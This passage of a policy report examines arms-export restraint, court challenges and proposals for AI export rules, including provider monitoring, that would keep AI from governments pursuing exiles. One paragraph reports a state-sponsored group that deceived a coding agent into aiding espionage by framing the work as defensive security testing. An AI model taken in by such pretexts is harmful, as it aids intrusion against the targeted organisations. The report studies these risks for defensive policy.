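| Germany | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |

A negative coefficient means that worse abusers were less likely to get weapons, especially dangerous ones. Johnson and Willardson found meaningful restraint only in American sales of land weapons to governments that scored 7 or 8. Even then, the United States was about as likely to sell those governments armoured vehicles as air-defence systems. American aircraft sales followed the opposite pattern. The coefficient implies that governments with the worst records had about three times the odds of those with the best.

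Their verdict may be a little harsh on Britain and France. The coefficients for land weapons imply that the odds of a sale fell by roughly two-thirds between the best and worst records, a larger relative drop than the American one. The change in probability looks tiny because most countries buy no tanks or guns from Britain or France in a typical year. But the estimates are imprecise, and all four suppliers' apparent restraint disappeared when the study covered only the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

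The buyer's GDP mattered more consistently, with larger economies more likely to get both land weapons and aircraft from all four suppliers. Suppliers also favoured existing customers in every case except German land weapons. This fits the idea that exporters make exceptions for good customers.

The study cannot show why any particular sale went ahead. It also could not fully control for lasting differences between countries, and it measures how governments treat people at home, which may not match how they treat exiles. Johnson and Willardson describe conflicting earlier findings on the United States. In one study, abuses made a country less likely to receive any American arms but did not affect the amount, while in another, abusive countries received more.

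There is some evidence that the EU's rules helped. Jennifer Erickson, whose work Johnson and Willardson review, found that European suppliers were more likely to arm states with poor human-rights records, but that the 1998 code reduced this tendency. The data end in 2004, before the criteria became binding, so they cannot show whether the present rules work.

### Challenges in European courts

Courts can enforce a rule that obliges ministers to refuse a licence. In June 2019 England's Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia. Ministers had not assessed whether earlier Saudi-led air strikes in Yemen broke the laws of war, so they could not properly judge the risk of future violations. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen. A year later it concluded that any violations had been "isolated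 incidents" and resumed licensing. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

Courts have been more cautious over parts for the F-35 fighter. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms licences for Israel because of the risk of serious violations in Gaza. It exempted F-35 parts that went into a shared international supply, arguing that stopping them would disrupt the whole programme. The Palestinian human-rights group Al-Haq sued, and in June 2025 the High Court dismissed the case. The judges held that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide whether Britain withdraws from such a programme.

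Dutch campaigners had more success in February 2024, when the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel because it found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the laws of war. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should not have made that assessment itself. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the exports suspended while it did so. By then the order had stopped direct deliveries for more than a year and a half, though Dutch parts could still reach Israel through other countries in the F-35 programme.

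### Why enforcement is weak

A supplier can't enforce conditions on use if it doesn't know what happens to its weapons after delivery. American defence staff abroad are often the first to hear that a buyer has misused or passed on a weapon, but State Department officials had not clearly told them what to report, according to The Intercept (2025). GAO found that the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the incidents it knew about, the department could not show that anyone had decided whether the law required a report.

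The Leahy laws depend on similar information. Human Rights First's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* counts 11 barred units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt as of February 2025, and none ever in Israel. These numbers partly reflect where officials look and what they are willing to believe, so they don't reliably show which forces commit the most abuses. Penalties on a unit can also fail to affect its members. After a Salvadoran police unit carried out unlawful killings in 2017, American support reportedly continued until the unit was disbanded the next year. Several of its officers then joined a new unit that later received American support.

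Commercial pressure affects decisions much earlier. At a 1992 inquiry into British sales to Iraq, the former minister David Mellor explained the motive as "Britain exports or dies". A 2001 study cited by Johnson and Willardson found, however, that stricter export limits would have almost no detectable effect on the British economy. But the losses would fall on particular factories, whose owners and workers have more reason to lobby than taxpayers, who would hardly notice the change.

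Refusing a sale or attaching conditions to it may also lead the buyer to seek another supplier instead of changing its conduct. In the 1990s the United States made the sale of attack helicopters to Turkey conditional on better treatment of the Kurds, and Turkey looked for helicopters in Russia and other countries.

Governments are more willing to punish individuals and companies than to cut off a whole country. By 2023 the State Department had imposed visa restrictions on 76 Saudis over acts of transnational repression, including Khashoggi's murder, while arms sales to Saudi Arabia continued. These restrictions do little harm to US interests, which is probably why Washington uses them, but they also put little pressure on the Saudi government. Penalties on companies can do more when they threaten their business. The Commerce Department put several spyware-related firms on its export blacklist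 under President Biden, and in October 2024 it removed one that had taken steps to stop the misuse of its technology.

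## What safeguards could be built into AI export rules?

An official who wants to keep AI from a police force that hunts exiles must first find a rule that covers the AI. Missiles and rifles are usually covered because they are on every major exporter's control list. AI is harder to cover because much of what a supplier provides never crosses a border, and some of it is free for anyone to download.

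### What export law covers now

Most exporting countries base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree which weapons and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) need a licence. The United States, Russia and nearly all EU countries belong to it, but China does not. The arrangement isn't binding. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

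A trained model can count as "software" or "technology" on these lists, as SIPRI explains in a backgrounder on AI and export controls. Either way, control usually depends on a link to another listed item. Software needs a licence if a list names it, or if its developers "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance. A model that a missile maker trained to steer its missiles would probably need a licence. A general-purpose model that can also answer questions about missiles probably would not, however capable it is.

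Most basic learning algorithms escape control because they have so many uses. Training data can reveal more about its purpose than an algorithm can, since people select and label it. Holiday photographs could train many kinds of systems, but infrared images sorted by type of tank suggest a targeting system.

Governments can also control unlisted items based on how the buyer will use them. These "catch-all" rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo, but they don't cover tracking down a journalist abroad.

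The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation can require a licence to export "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on its control list. These are items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if its government warns it that the buyer may use such an item for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. An exporter that learns this from its own checks must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Under European Commission guidelines from 2024, facial recognition software can count as a cyber-surveillance item in some circumstances.

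A general-purpose model would probably fall outside this rule because it isn't specially designed for covert surveillance, even if it can translate intercepted messages. "Internal repression" also fits a government's actions at home better than its pursuit of exiles, though an abduction abroad could count as a serious violation of human rights. The regulation applies only to exports from the EU, which has few frontier developers.

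The Biden administration proposed something similar in July 2024, with new licence rules for police and intelligence services in embargoed countries, but left office without completing it. In January 2025 its AI Diffusion Rule put closed model weights on the American control list for the first time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the listing covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. With that rule now largely gone, American coverage in December 2026 is uneven:

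| What the supplier provides | Position under American export rules |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | On the control list, with the need for a licence depending on the destination and buyer |
| Closed model weights | No specific listing since November 2026 |
| Published model weights | Exempt, because they are public |
| Chips rented over the internet | Not an export, though the company that ships the chips may need a licence if the data centre serves Chinese customers |
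| Hosted access to a model | Unsettled, although the Commerce Department restricted two models by letter in June 2026 |

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when the export is a file transfer, because customs officers have nothing to inspect. SIPRI notes that authorities must rely on specialised audits and digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters.

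### What Congress was about to change

In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico story reporting that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the measures. They were not yet law, and the negotiators had not released the final text.

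The most important of the three is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would apply the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing advanced chips for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or certain other embargoed countries. It would have to give them the application, the number of chips, the buyer's identity and the licence conditions, and certify that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of any of those countries.

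Versions of the bill differ on what Congress could do next. The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, gave lawmakers the 30 days' notice but no special procedure to stop the sale. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered for the House defence bill in June, let them block the sale with a joint resolution. Faisal reports that the December package would give Congress 30 days to block licences. It would also ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell-class chips to these countries for at least 18 months.

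Congress's power to block a sale would be limited. The president could veto the resolution, as with arms sales, and under the House wording Congress would have to override the veto before the 30 days ran out. Notifying Congress may matter more, because senators who know about a sale can embarrass or delay the department, as Senator Cardin did over drones for India.

The bill also covers the countries where Washington is least likely to trade access for favours, since it already denies most of them its best chips. Sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia or Thailand would not trigger the review, so neither the review nor the certification on surveillance would apply to an Emirati police agency that used American chips to find Saudi exiles.

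A separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers rented chips. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the House voted 369 to 22 in January to change that. The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network whenever the commerce secretary determined that the use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

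The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. Faisal describes the remote-access language in the December package as aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centres. That would be much narrower than the House bill, which could reach any foreign person in any country.

The House bill does not mention AI models, and a House committee that supported it referred to AI chips in the cloud, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. But hosted models run on controlled chips, so the department could probably use the new power to restrict such models too. That would settle much of the legal doubt about the June 2026 directive in the government's favour. Under the bill, the department must keep two committees informed of planned rules but does not need their approval.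 The bill gives foreign customers no notice, published criteria or appeal, so on its own it would make arbitrary cut-offs easier.

### Keeping AI from governments that pursue exiles

A rule to protect exiles should restrict uses of AI rather than types of model, since the same model can help find a missing child or a dissident. It could forbid exporters to supply a customer if they know, or their government has warned them, that the customer will use the AI to identify, locate or monitor people abroad because of their politics, journalism or religion. Some of SIPRI's proposals would help. It suggests that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to export control lists, and extend military end-use rules to buyers who might commit grave human-rights violations.

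The licensing agency would enforce such a ban for chips, and providers would enforce it for cloud services and hosted models. The main costs would be lost sales to security agencies and the staff needed to question those agencies. A government could evade the ban by calling its critics terrorists, as many already do. A government might also not need the supplier, because matching faces takes far less computing power than running a frontier model, and Chinese companies sell complete camera systems. The ban would do more good for tasks where a strong model saves the most labour, such as reading years of intercepted messages in several languages, though an open-weight model might be good enough for those too.

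Lawmakers could bar AI exports to any state that practises transnational repression. Section 6 of the US Arms Export Control Act does this for weapons, and Congress could extend it to goods that the Commerce Department licenses. That would achieve little by itself, since no president is known to have used section 6. Congress could strengthen the rule by requiring the president to submit a yearly report on offending governments, as Michael Glennon suggested in 1985, and its auditor could check that the report had been submitted.

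The law would also need a smaller penalty than a complete ban. Dozens of governments pursue critics abroad, and cutting them all off would punish their countries' hospitals and universities too. Barring only the police, intelligence services and interior ministry would hurt the supplier less, so a president would have less reason to avoid imposing it. The barred agencies could most easily evade the rule by buying through another ministry or a state-owned company, so a licence would have to forbid the buyer from reselling the chips and from sharing computing power with a barred agency.

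A supplier state could still use AI access to get hold of its own critics unless it forbade its officials to offer, delay, withdraw or restore access in return for help in detaining, deporting or spying on someone for political reasons. Ordinary extradition through the courts could continue, as long as nobody linked it to AI access.

Democracies would lose almost nothing from this ban except a bargaining option they should be willing to give up. But it would be easy to evade, because an official could mention a chip licence and an exile at the same dinner and let the other government infer the link. A duty to report such conversations would make evasion riskier. American companies already have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer asks them to join certain boycotts, and a similar rule could cover requests about exiles. Courts and government inspectors could then enforce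 the ban in the United States. China's government pursues more exiles than any other and also controls its country's courts, so its critics would have to rely on judges in the countries where they live.

### What a provider can detect and stop

All these bans depend on somebody noticing a breach. A 2025 dispute between Microsoft and an Israeli military unit shows how much a cloud provider can notice. On 6 August the Guardian, working with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language one, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Three months before the report, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

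Microsoft ordered another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and did not read the customer's files. Those records contained information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

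A provider can learn how much storage a customer uses, where it is and which tools the customer runs without opening a file. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance by cutting off the unit. A legal duty that applied to every large provider would make switching harder, especially if providers had to tell the licensing agency when they closed an account for this reason.

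The provider of a hosted model can see more because it processes every request. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The group deceived the model by presenting its work as defensive security testing, and broke into a small number of its targets. A security service looking for an exile could similarly claim to be searching for a missing relative. Monitoring requests would probably catch large or careless operations more often than it would catch a single search.

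Once a foreign government runs its own chips, the supplier learns much less. The Chip Security Act, another bill in the December package, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia has said it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. These tools could show that a chip had left its approved building, but not what its owner was doing with it. Inspectors could compare the site's electricity use and customer list with its licence, but they would need the host government's permission to enter.

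### Protecting recipients from sudden cut-offs

Governments that depend on foreign AI also worry that a quarrel between a supplier state and one of its companies could interrupt their hospitals' work. The June 2026 order came without published criteria, and Anthropic's foreign customers had no warning and no way to appeal. Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement with allies that would settle in advance what determines the level of capability an ally receives, when the supplier may restrict it, and how the ally is protected from abrupt withdrawal. The agreement would aim to make withdrawal "an emergency safeguard rather than a routine instrument of leverage".

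| Safeguard | Who would enforce it | Main cost | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Courts in the supplier state | Officials lose discretion, and adversaries learn the thresholds | Relying on vague terms such as "foreign policy" |
| Notice | The licensing agency | A risky model stays available for longer | Declaring an emergency |
| Independent review | A specialist agency, with appeal to a court | Expert staff | Keeping the decisive evidence secret |
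| Continuity for essential services | The provider, under a standing licence | Keeping an older model running | The supplier slows the service, or the recipient hides police work in a hospital account |
| Reciprocal security duties | Joint inspectors | Security spending, which poorer countries may struggle to afford | The supplier invents a breach, or the recipient conceals one |

Useful criteria would specify a measurable danger, such as a model's ability to break into a particular kind of network without human help. They could also list reasons that never justify a restriction, including a recipient's taxes, its votes at the United Nations and its membership in a rival coalition. The biggest obstacle to such a list is probably that a supplier that accepted it would give up most of its leverage, along with its freedom to act arbitrarily.

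Advance notice reduces leverage too. In the earlier example, a country would lose $1 billion during the six months it needed to replace American models. With three months' notice, it could do half that work before losing access. Its loss would fall to $0.5 billion, and the most it would concede to avoid a cut-off would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion.

A three-month notice requirement would need an emergency exception, because a government that learns of a serious jailbreak needs to act within hours. To keep governments from routinely using the exception to avoid giving notice, an emergency order could expire after 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. The order could also start with the smallest remedy likely to work, such as switching off one dangerous function or suspending one group of users.

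The review agency that Rasser wants Congress to create could apply the same process to every developer. The usual objection is that the industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the June shutdown showed the present system is already open to both. The agency could also work towards recognising allies' tests, so that the United States might accept an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. It would struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, because they can earn far more by building them.

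The supplier state could issue hospitals, power grids, water companies and emergency services a standing licence that would remain valid if it restricted other users. The licence need not cover the newest model. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June shutdown, so a government can restrict a dangerous model without ending the whole service. The licence would have to specify speed and quality, or a supplier could make the service useless while claiming to provide it.

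Chicago Policy Review suggests that, in return for access, recipients should meet common cybersecurity standards, report security incidents, apply controls on users and limit passing access to others. Because these duties reduce the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, they do not make access a bargaining chip in the way that an unrelated concession would, such as investment in American data centres.

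All these protections would be more credible in a statute than in a regulation. The Commerce Department can change an export regulation the day it announces the change, whereas a president needs Congress to repeal a law. The statute would also need to let foreign customers challenge an order in court. A foreign government might be reluctant to sue the US government, but a hospital group or a bank would have fewer diplomatic reasons to hold back.

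### One request under the combined rules

Suppose a country friendly with the United States asks for 12,000 advanced chips and access to a hosted frontier model. Its health ministry would use 9,000 chips to read medical scans. The interior ministry would use the other 3,000 and the model to search camera footage and translate intercepted messages. Two years earlier, one of its police units seized three exiled journalists and handed them to a neighbouring government without a court hearing.

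Under the rules of December 2026, American officials would look mainly for signs that the chips might end up in China or serve Chinese customers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not apply, because the buyer is not in a country it covers. The hosted model would probably not need a licence unless the Commerce Department sent the provider a letter requiring one.

The combined safeguards would work as follows:

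1. The licensing agency separates the two ministries' requests, so that the hospitals do not lose their chips because of the police.
2. It checks the interior ministry's record and bars the unit that seized the journalists until the government has investigated and punished those responsible.
3. It asks who approves each search and whether foreign governments can submit names. The ministry admits that its neighbour can, so the agency refuses the 3,000 chips and tells the provider not to supply the model. The ministry may apply again if it ends that arrangement and requires a judge's approval for searches.
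4. The agency licenses the 9,000 hospital chips. It requires a separate building, monthly figures on computing use and two inspections a year, and it forbids police accounts. The health ministry also gets hosted access for its scans, with three months' notice of any restriction.
5. The American ambassador hints that the refused chips might arrive if the country deports a blogger who has embarrassed the White House. The ban on such bargains makes this illegal, and an executive from the chip company who hears the remark has to report it.

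Eight months later, the model's provider notices that one hospital account is sending thousands of passport-style photographs every night. It suspends that account within a day but leaves the others running, so the hospital keeps its service. An independent reviewer hears from both sides within two weeks and finds that a police officer had borrowed the account.

The officer could have avoided discovery by loading an open-weight model onto the hospital's own chips. The hosted model's provider would then have seen nothing, and the monthly figures would have shown extra use but not its purpose. Inspectors might have found the program if they had known to look. The police could also have bought a few dozen older chips and a foreign camera system, in which case none of these rules would have applied.

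### Rival suppliers, privacy and double standards

Conditions on supply could send buyers to China. This is less likely for a buyer that needs a large data centre, because China could not easily supply the chips. It is more likely for a buyer of camera systems, which Chinese companies already supply widely, so an American refusal may do nothing to protect an exile at risk.

Software that anyone can copy is harder still to control. During the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source programs, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Open-weight models could undermine conditions on AI exports in the same way. It would make sense to put the strictest terms on chips and hosted access, where the supplier still has something to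 withhold, and to expect little from rules on published weights.

Predictability also affects whether buyers stay. Chicago Policy Review warns that broad or erratic restrictions could push allies to build their own systems or move closer to China. Beijing already makes use of American restrictions, denouncing the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved them into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Clear conditions and a right of appeal would give other countries less reason to agree with Beijing.

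Monitoring is more difficult because it can expose the people it is meant to protect. A request to find a dissident contains the dissident's name and perhaps a photograph, and a hospital's requests contain its patients' records. If a provider stores these requests, spies and hackers have a reason to break in, and American agencies may be able to demand copies if the company is American.

Providers can reduce the danger by first checking information that contains no names, such as the volume of requests, their timing and the tools a customer uses. Microsoft's second review found enough to act on without reading customer files. A provider could use an automated filter to flag suspicious requests and let staff read only those, with a second person's approval and a fixed deletion date. The law could also forbid intelligence agencies from using the records for anything else. Some governments would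 still not trust these safeguards. They could run their own chips under inspectors from a third country, though the inspectors would see less than a provider hosting the model does.

Finally, a recipient might object that human-rights conditions are really a form of leverage, and some are. A rule against using chips to track exiles addresses a risk that the chips create, so it does not turn access into a bargaining chip. Refusing chips to hospitals until the government frees its political prisoners goes well beyond addressing that risk. If the supplier promised chips in return for the prisoners' release and then delivered the chips, the case would meet all four conditions of the test.

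Officials who can waive a human-rights condition can trade the waiver for other concessions, even though many people would defend that bargain because of its purpose. They might demand the prisoners' release and then accept a military base instead months later. A supplier could guard against this by publishing its conditions, applying them to allies too, and forbidding officials to waive them in exchange for anything else. The UAE would be an early test, since it has helped other governments pursue their exiles and has promised the United States more than a trillion dollars of investment.
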